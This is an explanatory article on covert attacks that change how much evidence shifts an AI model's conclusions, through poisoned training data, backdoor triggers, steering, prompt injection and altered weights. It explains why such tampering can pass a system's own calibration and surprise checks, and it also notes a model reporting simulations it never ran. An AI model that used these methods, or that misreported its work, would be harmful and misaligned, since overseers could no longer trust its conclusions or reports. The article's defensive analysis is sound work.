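# Hidden attacks on an AI model's likelihoods, and how they differ from deception

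## Evidence, likelihoods and what a trained model learns of them

A likelihood is the probability of a piece of evidence if a given hypothesis is true. Every system that draws conclusions from evidence relies on likelihoods in some form, whether or not anyone wrote them down. A spam filter, for instance, depends on how often certain words appear in spam and in ordinary mail. An attacker who changes those figures can change the filter's conclusions without altering the mail. Likelihood tampering is deliberate alteration of this kind, and it is covert when the system's statements about itself (its confidence, alarms and explanations) stay normal. This appears to differ from deception, since a tampered system may accurately report the conclusion it reached.

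Several fields of research each cover part of this subject. They include work on attacks against Bayesian statistical models, work on backdoors, research on honesty and introspection in language models, and epistemology. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a feature the attacker chose. All of this work assumes a little probability theory. It also raises the harder question of whether a large neural network has any likelihoods to tamper with.

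### Bayes' rule in odds form

Take a monitor that judges whether a machine is faulty. Before any evidence arrives it gives the fault a probability of 0.5, which is its prior. A warning signal appears with probability 0.9 if the machine is faulty and 0.1 if it is sound. Bayes' rule fixes what the monitor should conclude when the signal appears:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a prior of 0.5 means odds of 1. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9. If there is no signal, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.9 and the posterior probability drops to 0.1.

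A signal affects the conclusion only through the ratio of its two probabilities. A rarer signal, with probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01, would change the monitor's odds by the same factor of nine. The conclusion also depends on the prior. If only one machine in a hundred were faulty, the same signal would turn odds of 1 to 99 into 1 to 11, a probability of about 0.08.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition: the log posterior odds equal the log prior odds plus the log-likelihood ratio. Starting from even odds, two independent signals each add log 9, giving odds of 81 to 1. Researchers like this form because separate influences on a belief should add, which they can test experimentally.

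The monitor also has a predictive distribution, which is the probability it gives to each possible observation, averaged over its hypotheses. The initial chance of a signal is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. After one signal, the chance of another rises to 0.82. Two observers can make the same prediction but revise it by different amounts after the same new evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a coin of unknown bias. An observer who starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and then sees k heads in n tosses, should predict heads with probability (k + 1) / (n + 2). One head in two tosses and twenty in forty both give 0.5, but one more head raises the first observer's prediction to 0.6 and the second's to about 0.51.

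Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Suppose the monitor inspects a thousand machines, half of them faulty. It should receive about 450 signals from faulty machines and 50 from sound ones, so nine in ten of the machines it warns about are faulty and its stated probability of 0.9 is calibrated. Checking this requires finding out which machines were faulty.

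Coherence is a different property, and it can be checked without outcomes. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that assigns 0.6 to one option and 0.5 to the only alternative, and so would pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that returns exactly 1. A monitor with false likelihoods can easily pass a coherence test, because Bayes' rule keeps its probabilities consistent even when the likelihoods are wrong.

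### Activations, probes and self-reports

One can read the two likelihoods directly from a simple monitor, but less directly from a neural network. A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called internal activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on these activations to detect some property, such as whether the network represents a statement as true.

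Probes have flaws too. *Stories in Space* (2026), which tracks how a model's interpretation of a story changes through the text, found that its probes were miscalibrated at first. A probe may also decode a property that doesn't affect what the network does next.

The other way to learn about a system's working is to ask it. A self-report is anything a system says about its own working, including a stated confidence, an alarm, an explanation or an answer to a question about itself. Researchers disagree about how much to infer from self-reports. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring how far flattery of the user distorts a model's probabilities, uses "belief" for the probability a model states, without assuming that the model has a matching internal state. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests for such a match by comparing the beliefs that models state with the choices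 they make.

Li and colleagues compared the rate of heads that a model states with the probability it gives to heads as the next item in the sequence. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, a written-out record of 64 tosses strongly moved the next-item probability (a slope of 0.74, where 1 means following the record exactly). In the three smaller models they tested, the same kind of record moved the stated rate much less, with slopes of 0.02 to 0.32. An ideal observer would give the same number for both. These models have more than one output that looks like a belief, even though nobody had tampered with them and nothing suggests an intention to mislead.

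### Likelihoods on paper and likelihoods in a network

In many statistical models the likelihood is a formula that someone chose. Linear regression assumes that each outcome equals a point on a line plus random noise, and the assumed distribution of the noise is the likelihood. This choice matters because halving the assumed spread of the noise makes every data point count four times as much.

Hierarchical models put unobserved quantities between the hypothesis and the data. ProteinWorld, an artificial test that Filbry and colleagues built, has this shape. Each of eight invented protein classes fixes a probability distribution over hidden attributes, and the results of six possible experiments depend on those attributes. The likelihood of a result y under a class θ is an average over all values a of the attributes:

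p(y | θ) = ∫ p(y | a) p(a | θ) da

The integral may be hard to compute, but every ingredient is on the page.

An active-inference agent also acts on such a model. Active inference is an approach from theoretical neurobiology in which an agent chooses actions by combining explicit beliefs about its surroundings with explicit preferences over what it will observe. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, describe agents whose world model consists largely of two tables. One describes how states of the world follow one another, and the other, the likelihood matrix, describes how observations depend on states. The fault monitor's matrix would have four entries, two of 0.9 and two of 0.1. Wilson and colleagues argue that an observer can inspect each component and reconstruct why the agent acted, in contrast to deep networks trained end to end. That seems right, but it assumes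 that the matrix the observer inspects is the one the agent computes with.

Training a large language model adjusts billions of parameters so that it predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word). Nobody gives the model a table specifying how probable each piece of evidence should be under each hypothesis. But the model assigns a probability to any text that follows any other text, so a researcher can put a hypothesis in the prompt and measure how probable the evidence becomes. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model's conclusions then change by the corresponding amount.

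In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested models from five families, none larger than about 14 billion parameters and all trained only on plain text prediction. In one test, they measured the probability a model gave the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" if the speaker's favourite novelist was Jane Austen and if it was Shakespeare, which gives a log-likelihood ratio. In separate runs, they measured how far the sentence shifted the model's log odds between the two names. For a perfect Bayesian, that shift equals the log-likelihood ratio.

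Across 6,460 such comparisons, Llama-3.1-8B showed a correlation of 0.739 between them but a slope of only 0.457. The direction of the shift matched in about 75% of cases. A fault monitor that discounted its evidence at that rate would raise its probability of a fault from 0.5 to about 0.73 after a warning signal that should raise it to 0.9. Larger models came closer to the ideal, but every model updated too little. Imran and colleagues do not know why, but suspect it has to do with the evidence sentences being much less probable than the names.

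A model's likelihood can mean two things. One is the probability the model gives to the evidence when the prompt supplies the hypothesis. The other is the effective likelihood, the weight the evidence actually has on the model's conclusions, which is the one that matters to anyone worried about wrong conclusions. The two differ in ordinary language models even without an attack.

### Prompts as evidence, steering as a change of prior

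*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026; first posted November 2025) is the boldest attempt to describe a language model's behaviour in these terms. It compares two ways of controlling a model without retraining it. One is to put examples of the desired behaviour in the prompt, and the other is activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations. The vector is the average activation over inputs that show a behaviour minus the average over contrasting inputs.

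Their proposal is that both methods change the model's belief in a hidden "concept", here a persona, and that they enter Bayes' rule at different places. Examples in the prompt act as evidence, through the likelihoods. Steering pushes the same way whatever the input, so it acts as a change of prior. With N examples and a steering strength of m, the formula is

log posterior odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

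Here b is the starting log prior odds, a is how strongly steering acts, and γ is the evidential weight of the examples. The exponent contains a discount, α, because earlier measurements had shown that each further example adds less than the one before. A Bayesian who treated the examples as independent would have an α of zero.

The main experiment tested Llama-3.1-8B on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The model was given between 0 and 128 examples of in-character answers, then answered yes or no to whether it would say a given statement. This was repeated at many steering strengths. The probability of an in-character answer rose along an S-shaped curve as the number of examples increased, and steering shifted the curve left or right. On held-out data, the formula's predictions had a correlation of about 0.98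 with the model's behaviour. The formula also predicted how many examples it takes for the persona to become more probable than the alternative, with a correlation of 0.97. Results were similar for Llama-3.1-70B and two small models from other developers.

The fit is impressive, and it supports the claim that, over a moderate range, the two kinds of intervention have additive effects on the log odds of the model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about what the network contains. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula's four parameters to averages over many prompts. The held-out points were other steering strengths, so the test was partly interpolation on a smooth surface. Very strong steering breaks the pattern and returns the answers to chance. The equation is also an ordinary logistic regression on two inputs, and a process that contains no hypotheses could produce the curve. Bigelow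 and colleagues leave open how, and in which layers, a network might implement likelihood functions.

You cannot tell from a single answer how much of it comes from the prior and how much from the likelihood. A monitor with prior odds of 3 and a likelihood ratio of 3 reaches a probability of 0.9 after one signal, as the original monitor does. A second signal distinguishes them, because it brings this monitor's odds to 27 and the original's to 81. In the formula, tampering with likelihoods would therefore appear as a change in γ, and tampering with priors as a change in b. This is an inference from the equation that the experiments did not test.

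Two later papers complicate the view that steering gives a model a new prior. In one, Li and colleagues used a steering vector to give a model the answer that a long record of coin tosses would have produced. In both of their 8-billion-parameter models, sixteen new tosses undid the change, while a neutral passage of the same length did not. The vector supplied the answer without the weight that a long record of evidence would have given it. Their task and steering method differ from those of Bigelow and colleagues, so the result does not directly refute that view.

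*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested steering in two settings. The steering vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical difference in activations between a prompt that naturally produces the behaviour and one that does not. Transplanting the natural activation at the steered layer alone had almost no effect. Steering can thus produce the right output without recreating the state that normally leads to it.

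### Do language models update as Bayesians?

The older objection to calling language models Bayesian is that the order of the evidence affects their conclusions. Multiplying likelihood ratios gives the same product in any order, so a Bayesian who regards the order of the data as irrelevant should reach the same conclusion however the data are arranged. Such a reasoner should also not expect its own predictions to drift in a foreseeable direction, which is known as the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) made this into a practical test in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, and *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that language models fail it even on simple synthetic data. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that when models in a mock trial met strong evidence first and weak evidence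 afterwards, the probability of conviction fell sharply. Instructing the models to follow Bayes' rule did not eliminate the effect.

*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models that break a defining rule of Bayesian inference can still predict nearly as well as a system that follows it. After 256 coin-like observations, and with slight smoothing of the models' probabilities, two Qwen models were only 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction worse than the exact Bayesian forecast. Their predictions were also closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the observed frequency, most clearly when there were few observations.

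Coin tosses are an easy case, however. In *BayesBench*, Jiang and Efroni (2026) tested seven models over several turns and found that larger ones were better at inferring a hidden quantity, sometimes matching the Bayesian posterior. The larger models were not reliably better at the forecasts that depend on that quantity. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models' updating starts out roughly Bayesian and gets worse as an interaction goes on.

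Letting the model work things out in text helps most. Filbry and colleagues found that without a reasoning mode, none of their five models updated accurately, and relying on the models' beliefs cut success at identifying the right answer by at least 30%. With reasoning on, recent models computed the simple ProteinWorld posteriors almost exactly. When the integral had no closed-form solution, Gemini-2.5-Pro reported the results of simulations it had never run, until it was given a Python environment to run them in. But ProteinWorld puts the exact likelihoods in the prompt, so success there shows that a model can calculate with likelihoods it is given, but not which likelihoods it uses otherwise.

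Li and colleagues come closest to measuring that. They expressed the firmness of a belief as the number of new coin tosses it is worth. A record of 64 tosses should be worth 64, whether the prompt lists the tosses or only states the count. Across nine models of 8 to 397 billion parameters, it was worth between 20 and 53 as a list and between 9 and 151 as a count, and the largest models did no better than the smallest. When a reasoning step first wrote the counts into the context, the record was worth 58 to 67 in either form. These results suggest that an attacker's change could be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, since even an untouched model weighs identical evidence so differently depending on its wording. This problem should be smaller for systems that reason in writing.

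None of this settles whether there is a likelihood inside the network. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reasonably argues that a Bayesian model can help explain a system that only approximates Bayesian inference. Any stronger claim requires looking inside the network, as Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) did in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. Their model recommends flights to a user whose preferences it must infer from earlier choices. One version, trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, agreed with that assistant 84% of the time. Another, trained on the flights that users really preferred, agreed with it 69% of the time.

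Probes could read something like the prior and the posterior from the middle layers of both models. Injecting a different belief into those layers changed the first model's recommendations roughly as Bayes' rule would require (a score of 0.77, where 0.5 is about chance) but hardly worked in the second (0.52). Probes could still read the belief in the first model's upper layers, but changing it there had no effect. A probe can therefore read a quantity from a layer where that quantity doesn't affect the model's output.

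The likelihood itself was harder to identify. Tsvilodub and colleagues used the size of the change in belief from one round to the next as a proxy, and their probe's readings correlated with the true change at 0.59. But a change in belief is an effect of the likelihood, so a network could show that change without storing how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis.

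## What it means to change a model's likelihoods covertly

Even if a neural network stores no likelihoods, evidence still shifts its conclusions by some amount, and an attacker can change that amount. Likelihood tampering can therefore be defined by its effect on how far evidence shifts a system's conclusions.

### Nominal and effective likelihoods

A system's nominal likelihood is the one in its written formula or documentation, as opposed to its effective likelihood. Anyone who can obtain the system's probabilities can measure the effective likelihood ratio by dividing the odds after a piece of evidence by the odds before it. For the intact fault monitor, a warning signal gives a ratio of 9, which matches the value in its table.

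The nominal and effective likelihoods can differ. Editing only the monitor's manual doesn't affect the monitor's conclusions, but an attacker who alters the code that reads the table can change every conclusion, even though an inspector who opens the table will find the correct figures. If the attacker changes the table itself, the nominal and effective likelihoods agree but are both wrong, so agreement between documentation and behaviour doesn't show that a system is intact. A language model has no nominal likelihood, so it has to be compared with an earlier copy of itself or with a model trained on clean data.

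### Four conditions

Covert likelihood tampering takes place when all of the following hold:

- an adversary acts on the system or on something that feeds it;
- the effective likelihood of some evidence changes as a result;
- the system reaches different conclusions because of that change;
- its self-reports remain normal for an intact system.

This definition combines ideas from several fields, and none of them uses it in exactly this form.

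Requiring an adversary excludes honest mistakes. An engineer who enters 0.1 and 0.9 in the wrong order produces the same table as a saboteur who swaps them on purpose. The US standards agency NIST (2025) similarly leaves failures caused by design flaws out of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The distinction matters because an attacker picks the errors that are useful to them. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out that statisticians who studied imprecise likelihoods mostly considered random contamination, whereas an adversary's changes have a purpose. They also count a failure to allow for an adversary as a kind of misspecification, meaning that the model's assumptions don't match how the data arise. A mistake and an attack can therefore occur together, as they do if someone tampers with the monitor's wire after its designers assumed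 that nobody would.

More evidence tends to correct a bad prior, but it makes a system with bad likelihoods more confident in its error. Suppose an attacker lowers the monitor's prior odds of a fault from even to 1 to 9. One warning signal brings the odds back to even, and a second raises them to 9 to 1. If the attacker instead leaves the prior odds even and swaps the monitor's two likelihoods, each signal divides the odds by nine, and after two signals they are 1 to 81. An attacker can also make a sound prior out of date by changing the world. Rios Insua and colleagues give the example of a spammer who raises the proportion of spam by sending more of it. The likelihood of each word stays the same.

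Goals and outputs come into play after likelihoods. Rios Insua and colleagues divide a learning system's work into an inference stage, which yields probabilities, and a decision stage, which picks the response with the highest expected utility. An attacker who makes downtime count for more than a broken machine can silence the monitor's alarm even though the monitor still assigns a fault a sound probability of 0.9. An attacker who rewires the display so that 0.9 appears as 0.1 also leaves the inference unchanged. Someone who sees only the display can't distinguish this from swapped likelihoods. They would need to see the same probability used elsewhere, such as in an automatic cut-off that stops the machine at 0.8. If the cut-off stops the machine while the display shows 0.1, the inference was sound. This is much harder to establish for a language model, because its answer is often the only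 conclusion anyone can observe.

In a covert attack, the system's self-reports match those of an intact system that reached the same conclusion soundly. They can't stay identical to what they would have been without the attack, because a stated probability is a self-report and the attacker wants to change it. When a signal arrives, the monitor with swapped likelihoods states 0.1 and raises no alarm, exactly as an intact monitor does when it receives no signal. A cruder attacker might set the likelihoods to 0.000001 and 0.999999, which is still likelihood tampering but isn't covert, because the monitor would start stating probabilities it had never stated before.

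A change to the likelihoods is also harder to hide when the system reports more of its reasoning. If the monitor printed its reasons, they would include the claim that a warning signal is rare in faulty machines, and anyone who knew the machines would see that this is wrong.

### Altered evidence, altered likelihoods

Now suppose the attacker leaves the monitor alone and inverts the wire, so that a signal arrives as silence and silence arrives as a signal. Write T(e) for what arrives when the true evidence is e. The monitor applies its correct likelihoods L to the wrong input:

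p(h | T(e)) ∝ p(h) · L(T(e) | h)

An attacker can leave the evidence e unchanged and replace the likelihoods L with L′(e | h) = L(T(e) | h). A monitor that receives e and uses L′ multiplies the prior of each hypothesis by the same number as a monitor that receives T(e) and uses L. If they start from the same prior, they reach the same posterior, so their conclusions can't be used to tell the two attacks apart. For the inverted wire, L′ is the swapped table, which gives a signal a probability of 0.1 if the machine is faulty and 0.9 if it is sound.

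The algebra holds for any prior and any fixed T, but L′ isn't always a proper likelihood. If the attacker cuts the wire, the monitor receives silence every time. L′ then assigns 0.1 to both observations for a faulty machine and 0.9 to both for a sound one, and these sum to 0.2 and 1.8 instead of 1. L′ still gives the right posterior, which depends only on ratios. But with the wire cut, the monitor's belief in a fault falls whatever the machine does. No proper likelihood could have this effect, because if one observation counts against a fault, another must count in favour of it. A reasoner who held L′ could predict the fall in advance, which would violate the martingale property. So it makes sense to define effective likelihood as a weight, which needn't obey the rules of probability.

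A defender who knows about the attack can sometimes undo it. Rios Insua and colleagues note that if the attack is known and invertible, the defender can recover the original data and proceed as usual. This works for the inverted wire but not for the cut one. More often the defender only suspects an attack, and must allow for every original input x that the attacker could have turned into the observed input x′:

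p(x′ | malicious) = Σₓ p(attacker turns x into x′ | x, malicious) · p(x | malicious)

If the attacker suppresses half of the signals from faulty machines, the probability of silence from a faulty machine rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55. A monitor that allows for this puts the chance of a fault after silence at about 0.38, while an unsuspecting monitor puts it at 0.1. Rios Insua and colleagues report that a spam filter that allowed for attacks was more accurate on attacked mail than an ordinary filter was on clean mail. A defender may therefore be right to change the likelihoods on purpose when evidence has been altered, and this isn't tampering because the defender makes the change.

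The two attacks are equivalent only for a single conclusion from a single input. Once the attacker stops tampering with the wire, the next reading is sound and so is the next conclusion. But a false table keeps distorting the conclusions the monitor draws from sound evidence, including old records that someone runs through it again.

The two attacks also differ in whether a second, intact monitor can reveal them. If the attacker inverted the wire, both monitors receive the same false input and reach the same wrong conclusion, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right. If the attacker changed only the first monitor's table, the two monitors reach different conclusions from the same input. An extra model therefore helps against altered likelihoods, but catching altered evidence takes an extra sensor.

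Repairs differ for the same reason. After an attack on the table, the logs of past readings are still accurate, so the owner can restore the table and recompute every conclusion. After an attack on the wire, the logs are false, and the owner can recover the true readings only if the attack is invertible. Retraining or replacing the monitor does not fix a wire that still inverts its signals.

### Points of entry

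To understand covert changes to a model's likelihoods, it is more useful to classify attacks by what the attacker changes than by where the attacks come from. Surveys of AI security often classify them by origin. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), for example, distinguishes flaws inside a language-model agent, attacks by outsiders, and threats from the agent's interactions with tools and other agents. It counts adversarial examples, backdoors, data poisoning and injected instructions all as outside attacks.

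| What the attacker changes | Effect on inference | How long it lasts | Intact second model on the same input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings or other inputs | Sound likelihoods meet false evidence | While the interference lasts | Usually misled as well |
| Training data | The model learns false likelihoods | Until someone retrains or repairs the model | Disagrees, if it learned from clean data |
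| Weights or code | Likelihoods change directly | Until someone restores them | Disagrees |
| Internal activations | The prior, the evidence or its weight may change | While the interference lasts | Disagrees |
| Text in the prompt | Adds false evidence or changes the weight of other evidence | While the text stays in the context | Probably misled as well |

The table's entries are inferences from the equivalence above, and adversarial examples are an important exception to the entry on inputs. An adversarial example is an input modified to make a particular model err, though a different observer may read it correctly. Rios Insua and colleagues show a handwritten 2 that still looks like a 2 to a person after the attack but that their classifier classifies as a 7. One could say that the attacker altered the evidence, or that the attacker exploited a flaw already present in the classifier's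 likelihoods.

An attacker can control a model's stated uncertainty in the same way. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025), the attacker starts from an input x and searches nearby for an altered input x′ that brings the model's output close to a target. The target can be a single figure, such as the average prediction, or a whole distribution over outcomes, which lets the attacker choose how confident the model will appear. In the basic version, the attacker knows the model, its prior and its posterior, but changes none of them.

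Data poisoning means altering, deleting or adding the data from which a model learns or infers. NIST reserves the term for training data, but many Bayesian models compute their posterior directly from a dataset, without separate learning and inference stages. For example, if the word "invoice" appears in 10 of the 1,000 spam messages in a spam filter's training set and 100 of the 1,000 legitimate ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.01 / 0.1, so the word counts ten to one against spam. An attacker who slips "invoice" into another 190 of the spam messages raises the ratio to 0.2 / 0.1, so the word counts two to one in favour of spam and the filter starts blocking real invoices.

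Whether poisoning the training set attacks the filter's evidence or its likelihoods depends on which inference one examines. During training it attacks the evidence, because the filter correctly counts false messages. Afterwards it attacks the likelihoods, because the filter applies a false table of frequencies to genuine mail. The prior is intact, since the share of spam in the training set hasn't changed, and the filter's documentation would truthfully list the poisoned frequencies.

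Attackers can also change the model's parameters directly, which NIST calls model poisoning. One way is through the supply chain, since many developers build on models that someone else trained. NIST cites research in which planted behaviours persisted through both later fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) and additional safety training. An attacker who controls the source code, which NIST treats as a separate capability, can leave the recorded likelihoods correct and change what the program does with them.

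NIST's lists of what attackers may control include training data, model parameters, code, inputs and outside documents, but not a model's activations while it runs. An attacker who could write to a running model's memory could presumably alter its weights too, which may be one reason NIST leaves activations out. Steering experiments show that activations are a separate point of entry.

Text is harder to classify because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into material that the model should treat as data, such as a web page. Xu and colleagues describe the underlying failure as a collapse of the boundary between instructions and content. An injected sentence might give the model a false observation, change how it weighs true ones, or change its goal without affecting its beliefs.

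### Backdoors as conditional likelihoods

Researchers call the input feature that activates a backdoor its trigger. NIST's example is a square of white pixels added to an image. Where the planted behaviour is a wrong inference, one can write a backdoor as a likelihood that changes only for chosen inputs:

- L̂(e | h) = L(e | h) if e lacks the trigger
- L̂(e | h) = L*(e | h) if e contains the trigger

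An attacker who plants a backdoor through poisoned data needs access first to the training set and later to the inputs, where the trigger must appear. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require both.

The formula is compatible with two mechanisms. The trigger might reverse the weight of the other evidence in the input, so that ten warning signals make the monitor more certain that the machine is sound than one signal does. Or the trigger might itself act as strong evidence for the attacker's answer. If it divides the odds of a fault by 81, two warning signals restore the original odds and a third raises them above that. Adding genuine evidence to a triggered input should show which mechanism is at work, although this is a prediction from the arithmetic, not an experimental finding.

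Many backdoors don't involve likelihoods. NIST describes a planted phrase that makes a model ignore its restrictions on any request. Such a model may draw the same conclusions as before about everything in the prompt but act on them differently.

### Borderline cases

If Bigelow and colleagues are right that activation steering changes a model's prior, then ordinary steering falls outside the definition, however well an attacker hides it. But an attacker could add the steering vector only when a certain kind of evidence is present, which would in effect change the model's likelihoods for that evidence. For example, if a signal normally raises the monitor's log odds by log 9, subtracting log 81 each time it arrives would lower them by log 9 instead, just as swapped likelihoods would. The steering studies didn't test such conditional attacks.

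Research on social learning deals with corrupted likelihoods explicitly. Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues (2020), in *Social Learning Under Inferential Attacks*, model a network of agents who want to know which of two hypotheses is true. Each agent updates its belief on its own observation by Bayes' rule, then combines the result with its neighbours' beliefs in a weighted geometric average. Malicious members want the network to settle on the wrong hypothesis, though they don't know which one that is. They use fake likelihoods L̂ₖ in the update and perform the averaging honestly. The network ends up certain of the wrong hypothesis if

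Σ(honest) uₖ · E[log Lₖ(e | true) / Lₖ(e | false)] < Σ(malicious) uₖ · E[log L̂ₖ(e | false) / L̂ₖ(e | true)]

Here uₖ is the influence of agent k, which depends on its place in the network, and E is the average over the observations that actually occur. The left side is the honest agents' evidence for the truth, and the right side is the malicious agents' evidence against it.

In a network of fault monitors, malicious members who swapped the likelihoods 0.9 and 0.1 would need more than half of the total influence to mislead the network. If they used fake likelihoods of 0.999 and 0.001, they would need about 24%, because each observation would move their log odds by log 999 instead of log 9. The simulations by Ntemos and colleagues follow the same pattern. Four malicious agents out of 15 misled the network when each observation was right 80% of the time. When observations were right 95% of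 the time, the four succeeded only in a star-shaped network with one of them at its centre.

A longer paper, *Deception in Social Learning* (Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues, 2021), proves a limit on such attacks. If the malicious agents' own observations carry no information about the truth, they can push the network towards one fixed answer, but no choice of fake likelihoods will mislead it under both hypotheses. A single malicious agent with informative observations can always succeed if it knows how strong the honest agents' evidence is and can make its fake likelihoods extreme enough.

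Whether this counts as likelihood tampering depends on who changes the likelihoods. A malicious agent that corrupts its own likelihoods sends its neighbours beliefs it has no reason to hold, which looks more like lying. For the network as a whole, though, an adversary has changed the weight of the evidence. Ntemos and colleagues also mention a version in which agents receive their likelihood functions from outside and a "malicious actuator" secretly modifies some of them. The affected agents then follow the protocol with a corrupted model of their own observations. This is the closest published description of covert likelihood tampering, and the same equations describe both versions. However, both papers assume the tampering is covert, since they analyse networks with no means of detecting an attack. They don't show that the corrupted beliefs would pass a check.

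The last case is a prompt that only tells a model to distrust a source. Suppose the monitor thinks there is a 0.8 chance that its sensor works and a 0.2 chance that it signals at random half the time. The probability of a signal is then 0.82 for a faulty machine and 0.18 for a sound one, a ratio of about 4.6. If the prompt persuades the monitor that the sensor has only a 0.2 chance of working, the probabilities become 0.58 and 0.42, and the ratio falls to about 1.4. The effective likelihood of a signal has changed, but only because the monitor updated its belief about the sensor. A sound reasoner who believed the prompt would do the same, so at the level of beliefs about the sensor, the attack consists of false evidence.

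If an adversary planted the message, it meets the first three conditions. The same words from the system's owner would be a legitimate instruction. It is less clear that the attack is covert, since the message is in the prompt in plain language and a model that explains its answer may well cite it. The attack becomes covert when the model discounts the sensor without mentioning the message in its explanation.

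## Why the system's own checks can show nothing

An attack on likelihoods stays hidden only if it gets past the checks a system runs on itself, and many of those checks use the likelihoods the attacker changed. A system can't use its likelihoods to show that those same likelihoods are wrong, unless the change also affects something else it can observe, such as how often signals arrive. This is an inference from results in Bayesian statistics, most of which concern unintentional errors. The fault monitor's figures below are invented.

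The central result is Dawid's proof, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), that a coherent Bayesian expects to be well calibrated. A coherent forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.3 on many days must expect rain on about 30% of them, however bad her forecasts are. *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics* (2024), a theoretical account of how researchers learn, makes a similar point about the martingale property, under which beliefs have no predictable drift. A Bayesian with a wrong model generally violates this property, but she expects no drift in her own beliefs because she doesn't question her model.

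### Swapped likelihoods at even odds

Suppose half of all machines are faulty, the monitor's prior is 0.5, and the sensor works properly. An attacker swaps the monitor's two likelihoods of a signal, so that they become 0.1 for a faulty machine and 0.9 for a sound one. The predicted signal rate is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, as before, and signals arrive from half the machines. The monitor's posterior for a fault is 0.1 after a signal and 0.9 after no signal. These average to the prior of 0.5, so the martingale property holds. The monitor is still 90% confident in every verdict, and its probabilities still add up to 1.

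Yet every update moves the monitor's estimate in the wrong direction. Of a thousand machines, 500 send no signal, and the monitor gives each of these a 90% probability of being faulty, but only 50 of them (10%) are.

More readings from the same machines don't expose the swap. After one signal, the swapped monitor calculates the chance of another as 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, the same as the intact monitor. The two monitors give any sequence of readings the same probability, because the swap only changes which half of the machines the monitor attributes the sequence to.

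A monitor could also calculate whether its evidence tends to lead it towards the truth. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* shows that it should if the decision-maker's prior and likelihoods are correct. With the intact table, a faulty machine raises the average belief in a fault from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The swapped monitor would also calculate 0.82, because it would use its own table to work out how often a faulty machine signals, but its average belief actually falls to 0.18 when the machine is faulty.

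Alarms for surprising evidence have the same weakness. Laskey (2013), in *Conflict and Surprise*, discusses them as a remedy for models that leave something out, such as a diagnostic system that confidently misdiagnoses a patient whose disease it doesn't cover. She reports general agreement that there is reason to suspect a model when evidence arrives that it had rated as highly improbable. But the alarm relies on the model's own probabilities. The swapped monitor gives every sequence of readings the same probability as the intact one, so the alarm goes off exactly as often as before the attack.

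### An uneven prior

The swap is much easier to see if faults are rare. Suppose one machine in ten is faulty and the monitor's prior is 0.1. Signals should arrive 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, but the swapped monitor predicts them 82% of the time. The attacker could correct the mismatch by also raising the prior to 0.9. The monitor would then start by assigning every machine a 90% probability of being faulty, which anyone who knew the machines would find odd.

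A more careful attacker can keep the prior and choose different likelihoods. If a is the probability of a signal from a faulty machine and b the probability from a sound one, the signal rate only requires that

0.1a + 0.9b = 0.18

Many pairs of likelihoods satisfy this equation. If a and b are both 0.18, a signal has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the belief in a fault at 0.1 when it should raise it to 0.5. If a is 0.09 and b is 0.19, a signal lowers the belief to 0.05.

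The neutralised monitor predicts the right signal rate, and its average posterior equals its prior, but its posteriors don't vary. An intact monitor would give a posterior of 0.5 for 18% of machines and about 0.01 for the rest, while this one gives 0.1 for every machine. This is a clue only to someone who has reason to think that the sensor is informative. Under the altered table the sensor is uninformative, so the posterior should always equal the prior.

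One published check measures how beliefs move without needing any correct answers. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, take a model's belief at the start and end of its reasoning and fit the line

change in belief = M × initial belief + constant

For a Bayesian, M should be zero. A positive M means the model tends to move further towards whatever it already believed. A study by He and colleagues tested six language models on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about academic papers, using a second model to identify their beliefs from the text. When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. In forecasting, predictions tended to be less accurate when M was further from zero, so the check is informative about ordinary failures.

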